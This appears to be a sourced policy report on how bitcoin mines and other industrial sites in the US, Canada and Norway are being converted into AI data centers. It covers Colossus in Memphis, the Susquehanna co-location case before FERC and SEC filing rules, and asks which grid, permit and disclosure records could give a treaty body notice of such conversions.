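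At the usual ratio, 770 MW of critical IT load needs about 1.2 GW of gross power. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* estimates that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 GW. The miners' AI sites, running at full power, would draw about 2.5 percent of that average. Their share of the power used by AI data centers alone must be larger, because most of the world's data centers in 2024 did other work.

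The IEA expected data centers to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. If the miners completed everything in Bernstein's July count and ran it at full power, their 7.5 GW would be about 7 percent of that. A treaty that missed all of these sites would therefore still cover most of the world's AI computing power.

They are large, however, compared with what a developer needs for one training run. At Epoch AI's estimated ratio for Helios, 770 MW would power chips equivalent to more than 900,000 H100s, about nine times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. This comparison is rough because the sites have different chips and several tenants. A single site like Helios can be enough for such a run, so the worldwide share doesn't show whether one unreported site would matter.

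### Outside the United States and outside the stock market

Every named site in the table is in the United States, and Texas has the most. Core Scientific also lists sites in Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina, North Dakota and Oklahoma. In New York, the governor ordered a one-year pause in July 2026 on new permits for data centers above 50 MW. In November, TeraWulf still expected to finish its buildings at Lake Mariner on schedule, but the pause could delay its plans for the retired coal plant at Cayuga. The order applies to new permits, so, like a construction rule, it could miss small refits if they don't need a new permit.

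Elsewhere, the clearest cases are in Canada, including IREN's sites in British Columbia. Keel has sites in Quebec, where cheap hydroelectric power attracted many miners in 2017 and 2018. HIVE, another miner that started there, signed a three-year, $220 million contract for GPU computing in June 2026.

Bitdeer's 16-year lease at Tydal, Norway, is worth $4.7 billion. The first phase is due by the end of 2026, making it the fastest of the four summer leases. A treaty that only the United States and China joined would not cover Tydal or the Canadian sites.

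The totals are much less informative about private companies. In June 2026, the data center developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in Genesis Digital Assets, a large private miner, and planned to turn its mines into AI cloud facilities (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). Sandmark's count leaves out such plans until a company discloses a contract with a customer. A private owner may never have to disclose one, so its mines could be converted to AI without entering the totals.

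Some mines belong to governments or to companies close to them. Bhutan, for example, mines bitcoin through its state investment fund. Bernstein's and Sandmark's figures can't show whether such miners are converting their sites, and a low total for a country may only mean that its miners publish little. State-linked mines could be the most important sites to count under a treaty between states that distrust each other.

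Public data on the bitcoin network can be used to estimate roughly how much mining power is left to convert. In early August 2026, the world's mining machines made an estimated average of about 903 exahashes (903 billion billion guesses) per second. The American Bitcoin machines that Hut 8 is evicting make about 14.9 exahashes per second on roughly 200 MW. If every miner were as efficient as these machines, the world's mines would have been using about 12 GW. The real figure is probably higher because many miners have older machines.

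The 12 GW could run about three million GPUs of the type IREN is installing for Microsoft if all of it went to AI and two-thirds reached the computers. Not all of it will go to AI, because many mines are too small or remote, or have power that the supplier can cut off. But the remaining mines use more power than all the deals in Bernstein's count, so a baseline declaration limited to sites with signed AI contracts would leave out most of the places where a conversion could begin.

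The network's total had also fallen by about 17 percent from its peak in October 2025. At American Bitcoin's efficiency, that drop corresponds to about 2.4 GW of stopped mining machines. AI chips have replaced some of them, and others may have been off only temporarily, because miners often shut down when summer heat pushes up electricity prices. But with bitcoin at half its record price, some owners will have closed their mines, and any of those mines that kept their grid connections are now dormant sites.

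## Which other industrial sites are being converted?

Developers are also converting factories, retired coal plants and aluminum smelters. In the best-documented cases, the factory had a large building but little power, while the coal plant and the smelter had large grid connections but no building worth keeping. At least two sites have been converted twice, from a smelter or coal plant to a bitcoin mine and then to an AI data center.

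### A factory in Memphis

xAI put its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) describes an air-conditioned building of 785,000 square feet with its own cooling tower. That is about six times the size of the mining building that Galaxy refitted at Helios. SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, describes the project in a filing for its share offering. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, xAI brought about 100,000 H100s online in 122 days by "repurposing the shell of an existing factory". The filing gives about two years as the usual time for a 100 MW data center on an empty site.

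The 122-day figure may be slightly too low. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said the computer came online over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on September 2, 2024. Counting back 122 days gives a start in early May, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first visible work, a new road, to April 24, 131 days before September 2. NVIDIA says that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips rolled onto the floor, so a rule triggered by the arrival of chips would have given less than three weeks' warning.

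The factory had far less power than the GPUs needed. *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a presentation by the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), says the factory's old substation could supply 8 MW immediately and 50 MW by August 1, after an upgrade. A new 150 MW substation was not due until 2025. By SpaceX's figures, each GPU needed about 1.3 kW, so 8 MW would have run roughly 6,000 of the 100,000 GPUs, even if none of it went to cooling.

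xAI made up the difference with portable gas turbines. They began to appear in June 2024, and by September there were at least 18. Michigan Public reports an estimate that they could power 50,000 homes, which is about 75 MW at the rate the article uses elsewhere. Together with 50 MW from the grid, that makes 125 MW, while Epoch AI puts the computers alone at 139 MW. Either xAI could not run everything at full power at first or it had more generating capacity than this estimate suggests. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, puts the eventual number of turbines at up to 35.

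The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that on May 1, 2025, the site was drawing 150 MW from the grid and xAI was starting to remove the temporary turbines. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) attributes 142 MW of this to the new substation, which xAI paid for, and 8 MW, or about 5 percent, to the old one, the factory's original connection.

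### Who knew about Colossus, and when

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced the project on June 5, 2024. Work had been visible for six weeks, and the computer would be running within three months. At the press conference, the chamber's chief executive would not say where the site was, citing "global security concerns". Michigan Public reports that city council members found out that day or the night before. The mayor and the utilities already knew, and the utility officials involved had signed nondisclosure agreements.

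The city council had little say over the project. ProPublica reports that the building already had industrial zoning and that xAI avoided a review by elected officials because it did not ask for tax incentives. The state issued a permit related to construction and stormwater. The utility's general counsel, Sink (2024), wrote that neither the utility's board nor the city council had to approve xAI's power request before it went to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis. A coalition of local environmental groups had complained of missing local approvals in a letter to TVA's board, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (2024).

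Two approvals mattered, but both came after the computer was running. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* lists a vote by TVA's board among the conditions for supplying the full 150 MW, along with a line upgrade, a new substation and an agreement to cut consumption when the grid is short of power. The board voted unanimously in favor in November 2024, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray*, two months after Musk said the computer was online. The second approval, an air permit, took longer. The county health department said in 2024 that it had no authority over mobile turbines unless they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. xAI applied for a permit that winter and received one for 15 turbines in July 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) calls the earlier turbines unlawful, which the health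 department disputes.

Colossus 1 is a refitted existing building. Its tenant has since changed too, as Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its computing capacity. Epoch AI saw no major change at the site between February and mid-June.

### A second building, with power from another state

For Colossus 2, xAI took over another large building in Memphis, on Tulane Road, and later expanded beside it. The city's utility, MLGW, knew less about the project this time. It said in its 2025 update that it was not studying the site's effect on the grid because xAI had not submitted a final power request.

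The power came from Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI had acquired a former Duke Energy power plant there. xAI installed temporary gas turbines in Southaven, but has since agreed with the state's environmental regulator to remove all 69 by July 2027, and is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data center had 946 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026, nearly three times as much as Colossus 1.

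SpaceX says the first group of chips at Colossus 2 took 91 days. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to the end of February 2025 and believes those chips were running by October 19, almost eight months later. The company's count probably begins well after the first work on the site. If a notice period ran from the "start of conversion" and the rule didn't define that event, an operator could shorten the period by months in the same way.

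### Retired coal plants

Developers want retired coal plants mainly for their grid connections. Lake Mariner stands on the site of the 700 MW Somerset coal plant, according to TeraWulf's *Our Sites*. In Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s Lake Mariner Campus*, TeraWulf executive Nazar Khan says "we" acquired the plant in 2016 with a commitment to retire it, and that it closed in 2020. The site still has the grid connection from the plant, which is now gone.

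The site's second conversion, from bitcoin mine to AI, began in October 2024, when land clearing started for the first AI building, according to Epoch AI. Mining continued during construction. At the end of September 2025, Lake Mariner had 245 MW of mining capacity and only 22.5 MW for AI and similar computing. Nearly all of the AI capacity is in new buildings on a site that already had power. New York's pause did not change TeraWulf's schedule, so the company probably had the main permits for these buildings before the pause began.

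To turn a power plant into a data center, the new owner needs permission to draw power from the grid as a customer, which may require another grid study. The plant's lines were built to carry electricity out, though they can also carry it in. Lake Mariner was already a large electricity user from years of mining when the AI buildings arrived. A plant like Cayuga would go straight from coal to AI without first becoming a large electricity user.

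### Aluminum smelters

An aluminum smelter runs a very large electric current through molten material day and night. Its grid connection was built for heavy, constant consumption, so it suits a data center better than a power plant's connection does. Khan says the smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, used roughly 480 MW continuously for 40 years and had five separate transmission lines.

Century Aluminum closed the Hawesville smelter in 2022 and sold the site, which had been dormant for almost four years, to TeraWulf in February 2026. TeraWulf is building its Justified campus there for Anthropic. In an energy plan for the state, TeraWulf (2026) describes keeping the transmission lines and the 482 MW connection while demolishing the old works. It expects to spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on new buildings and permanent infrastructure, and expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on computers.

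TeraWulf could use the existing lines, but it still needed approval for a new power contract, which it signed with two local electric cooperatives in March 2026. They submitted it to the state regulator in April, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026) records its approval on August 21. That took four months, while a new connection can take years. An existing connection doesn't guarantee spare electricity, however. Under the contract, one of the cooperatives will buy the power on the regional wholesale market, and in a severe shortage it will cut off the data center before its rural customers.

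TeraWulf also obtained permits for stormwater, water withdrawal and building in the Ohio River floodplain. As of August, it still planned to apply for an air permit for its backup generators. It announced the purchase on February 2 and held a public meeting on February 24 that about 200 people attended. Workers were still driving foundation piles in November, so the public had known about the project for at least nine months before any chips could run. The contrast with Memphis is partly due to local law, since Kentucky's regulator reviewed the power contract in public. The demolition and new buildings also took time that xAI did not need.

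### From smelter to mine to AI at Rockdale

Riot's campus at Rockdale, Texas, is on former Alcoa land, according to Connect CRE's *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site*. Riot mined bitcoin there on rented land before buying about 200 acres for $96 million. Bitcoin Magazine lists a 700 MW grid connection, a water supply and fiber among the site's assets. The land has changed use twice, from smelting to bitcoin mining and then to data centers, but it is unclear whether Riot uses any of Alcoa's buildings or how much of the present grid connection dates from the smelter.

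Riot's first AI tenant was AMD, which leased 25 MW in early 2026. *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, calls the work a retrofit and puts its cost at $89.8 million. That is $3.6 million per MW, just over a quarter of the cost per MW of critical IT load at Helios. If the figure is correct and complete, the refit was light. Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* reports that Riot finished the 25 MW in the second quarter, no more than six months after the lease.

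The later 191 MW lease to Anthropic is much larger. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, an announcement by Riot's lawyers at Foley & Lardner, confirms that the figure is critical IT load, not gross power. Riot plans to deliver 96 MW by December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. This schedule suggests new halls, so Rockdale may combine a refit with new construction.

### An existing building is not the same as existing power

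| Site | Earlier use | Existing building used for AI? | Existing grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Factory | Yes | 8 MW, with an upgrade to 50 MW planned |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Large building on Tulane Road | Yes, with new buildings added | Too small to matter; power came from Mississippi |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Coal plant, then mine | Only a 2 MW hall | About 500 MW |
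| Hawesville, Kentucky | Smelter | No | 482 MW |
| Rockdale, Texas | Smelter, then mine | Apparently, for the first 25 MW | 700 MW |

The 500 MW for Lake Mariner is the site's current capacity in Baxtel's *TeraWulf Completes Latest Data Center at New York’s Lake Mariner Campus*.

A notice rule for refits of existing buildings would cover both Memphis sites and the first AMD phase at Rockdale. It would not cover Hawesville or nearly all of Lake Mariner, where the developers kept the existing power supply and put up new buildings. If a treaty body instead listed every site with a grid connection of at least 100 MW and required notice when one switched to AI, the rule would cover Lake Mariner, Hawesville and Rockdale, but not the Electrolux factory, even after its planned upgrade to 50 MW.

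That list and a rule on new construction would both cover the new halls at Lake Mariner and Hawesville, but even together they might miss Colossus 1. xAI kept the factory's shell, and the new substation and outdoor work would count only if the rule defined construction broadly. Leaving out Colossus would be serious, since NVIDIA called it the world's largest AI supercomputer. Lowering the list's threshold to 8 MW would add the factory, but also many ordinary factories and warehouses that will never house AI chips.

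## What happens when a data center plugs into an existing power plant?

A developer can get a grid connection from a retired power plant, and both a connection and electricity from a working one. Co-location means siting a data center at a power plant and connecting it there. The best-documented American case is the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which powered a bitcoin mine before Amazon arrived. In November 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) refused to let the plant send more power directly to the data center site. Seven months later, Amazon and the plant's owner agreed to a supply four times as large through the public grid, an arrangement that did not need FERC's approval.

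### Before the meter or through the grid

FERC (2025) defines a co-located customer as one with a physical connection to a power plant's equipment, on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the transmission grid. A meter near that point records what the plant delivers to the grid, so the industry calls this arrangement "behind the meter". In a "front-of-the-meter" arrangement, the plant sends all its output to the grid and the data center takes power from the local utility's lines, even if the two are next door.

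The Susquehanna power plant can generate 2,520 MW. If a data center took 480 MW directly from the plant, behind the meter, the grid would receive at most 2,040 MW, and the 480 MW would not count as grid demand. If the data center took the same power through the grid, one meter would record the plant's full output and another would record the data center's use. Two utility companies that opposed the Susquehanna plan argued that moving a meter changes how the electricity is accounted for but not how it physically flows.

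| | Behind the meter | Through the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Data center's connection | To the plant's equipment | To the utility's lines |
| What the plant's grid meter shows | Output minus the data center's use | Full output |
| Who meters the data center | The plant, on terms in its connection agreement | The local utility |
| Main question for engineers | Can the grid manage with less from this plant? | Can the grid serve another large customer? |
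| Typical paperwork | A study and a change to the plant's connection agreement | A request for utility service and a retail supply contract |

FERC regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states, while the states regulate most retail sales. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) explains why co-location came before FERC. Since 2003, grid operators have had to use a standard agreement to connect power plants larger than 20 MW, and an operator that wants different terms must file them with FERC and justify each one. The standard agreement had no terms for a data center behind a plant's meter, so the grid operator had to file special terms for the Susquehanna plant in a public FERC record.

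### The mine and the campus at Susquehanna

Talen Energy owns most of the plant. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., manages the area's transmission system, and the utility PPL owns the local lines.

The plan became public in April 2021, when PJM filed an agreement to study connecting Susquehanna's two reactors to "large data center loads". In February 2023 PJM filed a new connection agreement that allowed up to 150 MW behind each reactor, or 300 MW in all. Susquehanna had to install equipment to keep grid power from reaching the new customers. Nobody objected, and FERC's staff approved the agreement by letter six weeks later.

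The first large customer was a bitcoin mine called Nautilus, a joint venture between Talen and TeraWulf, the mining company that owns the Lake Mariner campus. They built the mine and started it in early 2023, and TeraWulf sold its share to Talen in October 2024.

In March 2024, a year after the mine arrived, Talen sold Amazon Web Services its Cumulus data center campus, which connects directly to the plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*, Amazon planned a 960 MW data center there and signed a long-term agreement for power from the reactors.

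According to FERC's 2024 order, one of Susquehanna's reactors shut down unexpectedly in November 2023, and the facility connected to the plant drew power from the grid for several hours instead of switching to the other reactor. Susquehanna paid for the electricity and installed more protective equipment. The order calls the facility only "Co-Located Load", but it was probably the cryptocurrency mine, since the incident happened four months before the sale to Amazon.

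The agreement set a limit in megawatts and required certain electrical protections, so it mattered little whether the site was a mine or an AI data center. If the owner had replaced the mining machines with AI chips and stayed below 300 MW, it probably would not have needed a new agreement. At the ratios used earlier for converted mines, 300 MW of gross power could run about 76,000 GPUs.

### The request for 480 MW

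In June 2024, three months after the campus sale, PJM asked FERC to approve an increase from 300 to 480 MW. PJM's engineers had found that the plant could divert 480 MW without a material effect on the grid, but more would require upgrades. The filing also disclosed that Susquehanna had proposed equipment able to carry 960 MW, the same size as Amazon's planned data center, so readers could learn the project's likely final size even though the request covered only half of it.

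Most of the new terms dealt with outages. If the reactor serving the data center stopped, the other could take over only with PJM's permission, because it was also obliged to supply the grid. The agreement prohibited equipment that would make the switch automatically. If the plant's output failed, a breaker would cut off the data center before it could draw on the grid.

Some of the terms resembled a change-of-use rule. PJM and PPL would have had the right to review and approve changes to the load or to the configuration that PJM had studied. Susquehanna would also have had to follow PJM's normal procedure before adding load beyond 960 MW. PJM wanted this in writing because the owners of some other plants claimed they could add co-located load without telling the grid operator or the utility.

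PJM also asked for contact details for the company operating the data center's electrical facilities, because PJM might have no contract with that company. Susquehanna would have remained responsible for any breach, regardless of who owned or controlled the load. PJM's legal relationship was mainly with the power plant, not with the company that would run the computers.

Exelon and AEP, which own other utilities in PJM's region, objected that the data center would still depend on the grid for services such as backup and stable frequency but would pay nothing for them. They estimated that other customers might have to cover as much as $140 million a year. Susquehanna replied that this figure was what PPL would have charged a 480 MW customer for service through the grid, and that PPL had no such cost to pass on because it had built nothing for the data center.

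Susquehanna's criticism of the estimate is convincing, because charges that a utility never bills are not the same as costs to its other customers. But Exelon and AEP had a point that co-located customers depend on the grid. PJM told Maryland regulators in September 2024 that any co-located customer benefits from the grid while consuming power, because the two are electrically connected. Constellation, another nuclear plant owner, disagreed, arguing that protective equipment could fully isolate such a customer.

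PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for problems in the region's power markets, worried more about the precedent. The monitor warned that if every nuclear plant in the region made a similar deal, the grid would lose much of its cheap power and prices would rise. PPL supported the new agreement because it was safer than the existing one, under which a load that PPL could not normally see might suddenly appear on its lines.

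### Why FERC rejected the request

FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one, with two commissioners not taking part. The majority, Mark Christie and Lindsay See, ruled that PJM had failed to show that something unique to Susquehanna made the amendment's special terms necessary. Many of the terms closely followed general guidance on co-location that PJM had published that spring, and other plants wanted similar arrangements. The majority did not decide whether co-location was unfair to other customers or dangerous for the grid, and acknowledged that the case left "multiple important questions unresolved".

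In a separate opinion, Christie wrote that he had an open mind about co-location and that PJM could try again. He was concerned that approval would become a precedent before FERC understood the effects on reliability and consumer costs. FERC held a technical conference on those questions the same day.

Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented, arguing that the exception for special terms was meant for first-of-its-kind arrangements like this one. He also saw the rejection as a risk to national security, because the United States needs data centers to keep its lead in AI. Christie answered that nothing in the record proved this. Phillips's argument on reliability was stronger, because the rejection left the existing 300 MW agreement in force without the added protections that PPL wanted.

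Phillips would have approved the amendment and required PJM to report regularly on how the arrangement was working, including its use of backup power. Those reports would have provided continuing oversight of the electricity supply, but not of the computers.

PJM did not pursue the amendment further, but Susquehanna asked FERC to reconsider. In April 2025 the same three commissioners voted the same way, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Sustains Order Rejecting Expanded Susquehanna Co-located Load Arrangement* (2025). FERC clarified that others could still file special agreements for co-located data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC again rejects co-located load increase proposal at nuclear facility* (2025). Susquehanna took the case to a federal appeals court. In its *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), FERC asked the court to dismiss the appeal,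 partly because Talen had by then agreed to abandon the arrangement.

### Four times the power, without FERC

Talen and Amazon announced the new arrangement on June 11, 2025. Power Magazine describes a 17-year, $18 billion contract for up to 1,920 MW, about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. The reactors send their power to the grid, PPL delivers it, and Talen sells it to Amazon as a licensed retail supplier. The existing direct supply was to move to the same arrangement after changes to the transmission lines. Talen expected those changes in spring 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*.

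Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant* notes that supplying Amazon through the grid does not need FERC's approval. Amazon becomes a retail customer of the grid, so the plant no longer needs special terms for a data center behind its meter. The change also addresses much of Exelon and AEP's complaint, because a customer on PPL's lines pays for delivery.

The new contract is less specific than the old connection agreement about where the computers will be. BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon* reports that Talen can deliver the power to the campus beside the plant or to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, so an outsider who knows the contract's total can't tell how much AI capacity to expect at any one site. The public learned of the deal from a company announcement rather than a FERC case, and securities disclosure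 rules serve a different purpose from grid rules.

### New rules for co-location

By FERC's November 2024 conference, developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of co-located load, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. That is more than the gross power in all the miners' AI deals in Bernstein's July 2026 count, although a study request is much less certain than a signed lease.

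FERC opened a general review of PJM's rules in February 2025. That December it found the rules unreasonable, partly because they did not tell companies what steps to take to set up co-location. Different utilities in the region had been handling similar projects in different ways. A fact sheet from FERC lists four kinds of grid service from which the customer representing a co-located data center must choose:

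- Ordinary network service, the main service that PJM already offered.
- A temporary, interruptible service for customers waiting for the grid upgrades that ordinary service requires.
- Guaranteed service up to a fixed amount of power, for a data center that agrees to limit what it draws from the grid.
- Interruptible service up to a fixed amount of power.

The plant's owner must also name a customer who will take the grid service on the data center's behalf. This closes part of the gap that Exelon and AEP described, because PJM will have somebody to bill. The customer's name doesn't necessarily identify the AI developer, since the customer can act for another company.

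FERC set prices and conditions for the new services later, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (June 18, 2026). It accepted some of PJM's proposed rules, rejected others and gave PJM 60 days to file corrections.

The new rules could make individual projects less visible to the public. Susquehanna's plans went before FERC because PJM wanted special terms. FERC anticipated in its court brief that general rules could replace such case-by-case agreements. Once a standard agreement covers co-location, a plant owner who accepts it may not need a separate FERC decision. That is good for developers, and PJM would still have to study the project, but outsiders might lose the detailed evidence about new sites that a contested case provides.

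### New rules for large customers on the grid

FERC's June 2026 orders to six grid operators deal with large customers that take power through the grid. FERC (2026) suggested defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) lists two further conditions: the customer connects at 69 kilovolts or more, and it is not part of a co-location arrangement.

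A bitcoin mine that has drawn 100 MW for years is already a customer, so if its owner replaces the machines and asks for no extra power, the conversion might not count as a "new" large load. The 50 MW threshold can also leave out substantial sites, since 50 MW of gross power can run nearly 13,000 GPUs at the usual ratios.

The June orders told the grid operators to defend their current rules or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any rules. According to Holland & Knight (2026), FERC wants any changes to apply to future arrangements without disrupting existing commercial agreements. A mine that already has a power contract might therefore keep its old terms through a conversion.

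FERC first set an August 17 deadline for answers, then extended it to mid-November, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed, for FERC's consideration, studying large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review. Other operators' proposals focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and clearer information about costs. A one-year study would give the grid operator plenty of warning of a new data center, but only if the developer had to apply for the study.

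In January 2026, FERC approved a special study process for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region in the central United States. It approved a conditional service for those customers in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

FERC's authority has limits, however. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A notice rule for AI sites that relied only on FERC's existing powers could face a similar objection, since several states have their own laws on large electricity users.

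### Restarting closed reactors

Technology companies are also paying to bring closed reactors back. In 2024 Constellation agreed to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019, and to sell its power to Microsoft for 20 years. NextEra and Google announced a similar plan in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020. Both plans send the power through the grid, so the data centers can be far from the reactors. A restart needs approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and produces a long public record about the reactor's safety. That record can show that a technology company expects to need several hundred megawatts, but it may not show where the AI chips will be. International safeguards on closed reactors have a different purpose, which is to account for nuclear material and check how the plant is used.

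### What the Susquehanna filings revealed

The Susquehanna filings gave remarkably good advance notice of a large computing site. The study agreement appeared almost three years before Talen sold the campus to Amazon. Later filings gave the plant's location, the amount of power and the possible expansion to 960 MW. In Memphis, by contrast, the public heard about Colossus only after work had begun.

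But the filings were about electricity. PJM needed to know what would happen if a reactor stopped, and the other utilities wanted to know who would pay. AI came up mainly in Phillips's argument for approving the power supply. FERC did not examine how many AI chips Amazon would install, who would use them, or whether they would train new models. It had no reason to, because the same connection agreement could have served a factory.

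The terms on backup power may give a small clue about whether a site is used for mining or AI, because an AI data center needs backup power far more than a mine does. According to Exelon and AEP, the earlier agreements contained no mention of backup generation, but the amendment filed after the Amazon sale had detailed terms for it. But this is weak evidence of a change from mining to AI, because the load in November 2023 was already supposed to switch to the second reactor.

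Several kinds of project would produce no filing like the one at Susquehanna:

- The owner of a co-located mine installs AI chips without exceeding the power limit in its agreement.
- A mine on the ordinary grid switches to AI without asking for more power or a new connection.
- A data center buys power from a plant through the grid, as Amazon agreed to do in 2025. The utility may have to study the connection, but the supply contract doesn't need FERC's approval.
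- A developer builds its own generators and never connects to the grid. It may need air permits, as xAI did for its turbines in Memphis, but it needs no grid connection agreement.
- The site is on the main Texas grid, where FERC has little authority. This covers Helios, Childress and Rockdale, so some of the largest conversions of bitcoin mines are outside the federal rules.

In most of these cases, a utility or grid operator still knows that a large customer is there and how much power it uses, but doesn't need to know what the computers are doing. If an owner replaced 100 MW of mining machines with 100 MW of AI equipment, the electricity bill could stay the same.

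## How early do company filings and hosting contracts reveal a conversion?

A conversion usually changes the owner's finances even if the electricity bill stays the same, and a company listed on a stock exchange has to tell its investors about that change. At Black Pearl, a bitcoin mine in West Texas, company announcements gave about nine months' notice before the first capacity was ready for Amazon. Riot gave at most six months' notice of a smaller refit at its Rockdale site. Private and state-owned operators may give no notice.

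### What a listed company has to publish

In the United States, a listed company reports major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) explains that the count starts on the first business day after the event. A contract signed on a Monday must therefore be reported by Friday, and one signed on a Tuesday by the following Monday. If there is no public holiday, the deadline falls four to six calendar days after the event.

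Item 1.01 of Form 8-K covers a "material definitive agreement", meaning a binding contract that matters to investors. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K*, it applies to agreements outside the ordinary course of business. A miner's first AI lease clearly qualifies, but later leases might not once the company mainly rents out data centers, although the rules also cover ordinary contracts on which a company substantially depends. Former miners could therefore have to report fewer of their leases as they leave mining.

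A company may announce a contract before it files the text. PwC's *Section 102. Item 1.01 Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement* reproduces guidance in which SEC staff encourage companies to attach the agreement to the 8-K but don't require it. Since 2019, companies have also been able to black out sensitive terms without asking the SEC first.

A company can wait until its next quarterly or annual report to disclose an event that doesn't need a current report. Cipher Digital, the owner of Black Pearl, published its results for the second quarter of 2026 on August 4, 35 days after the quarter ended. An event on April 1 could have stayed out of the public record for about four months.

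Annual reports are slower, but a treaty body could use them to start a baseline list of mines, at least for listed companies, because they describe sites before anyone plans to convert them. Cipher's report for 2025, reproduced by edgar.tools, dates the company's lease of about 75 acres at Black Pearl to December 2023, a year and a half before mining started there.

FindLaw notes that foreign private issuers, the SEC's term for most foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, are exempt from the four-day deadline. They use Form 6-K, which has different requirements, according to M2 Compliance's *Frequently Asked Questions about Form 8-K*. The form mostly repeats what a company publishes in its home country, so the timing depends largely on that country's rules. The owners of two identical mines could therefore report conversions at different times because they are incorporated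 in different countries.

Many miners also publish monthly updates on how much bitcoin they mined and how much computing power they are running. A sharp drop can mean a conversion has started, but miners also switch machines off in hot weather or when the bitcoin price falls. These updates are voluntary, and a company has less reason to continue them once mining is no longer its main business.

A company's accounts can contain a similar clue. Cipher's balance sheet for the end of 2025 included $95 million of mining machines held for sale, up from nothing a year earlier. Cipher Digital (2026) published it on February 24, 2026, the month mining at Black Pearl ended. Readers could have seen from it that the company was getting rid of machines, even if it had never mentioned Amazon, but not what would replace them.

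### What a hosting contract discloses

The published terms of a hosting contract tend to cover what investors need to estimate the rent and the risk that it won't be paid. Documents for a bond sale can be more specific than the first announcement, because lenders want to know when the rent starts and who will pay if the tenant doesn't. The table gives the main terms for Black Pearl, mostly from Blockspace's *Cipher Mining pursues $2 billion debt offering for Amazon data center* and from Parameter.

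| Term | Black Pearl |
|---|---|
| Location | Wink, Texas |
| Power | 300 MW gross, 216 MW critical IT load |
| Delivery | Halls ready for racks between September 2026 and February 2027 |
| First rent | October 1, 2026 |
| Length | 15 years, with three optional extensions of five years |
| Tenant | Amazon Data Services, with a guarantee from Amazon.com |
| Construction costs | Amazon pays for overruns above $9.5 million per MW of critical IT load |
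| Number and type of chips | Not in the published terms |
| Workload and end users | Not in the published terms |

A landlord can do its job without knowing whether its tenant is training a new model or answering customers' questions. At Barber Lake, another Cipher site in Texas, the lease requires Cipher to supply power, environmental controls, physical security and connectivity, none of which depends on which kind of work the tenant does.

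Outsiders can estimate the number of chips only roughly from a site's power. At IREN's ratio of 380 GPUs per MW, Black Pearl's 216 MW would support about 82,000 GPUs. But Amazon also designs its own AI chips, so the real number could be quite different.

Contracts for AI cloud services can reveal more about the hardware, because the former miner buys the chips itself. IREN's agreement with Microsoft specifies Nvidia GB300 GPUs and 200 MW of critical IT load at Childress, according to Blockport's *AWS, Microsoft Lease Miner Power for AI Data Centers*. IREN's spending on GPUs is also public, so outsiders can estimate the computing power fairly well, but they can't tell what Microsoft will use it for.

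Even a named tenant may not be the company using the chips. The tenant at Barber Lake is Fluidstack, which rents computing to other companies. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations there and received warrants to buy about 5.4 percent of Cipher's shares. That makes Google's interest in the project obvious but doesn't show whose models will run at the site.

### Black Pearl, step by step

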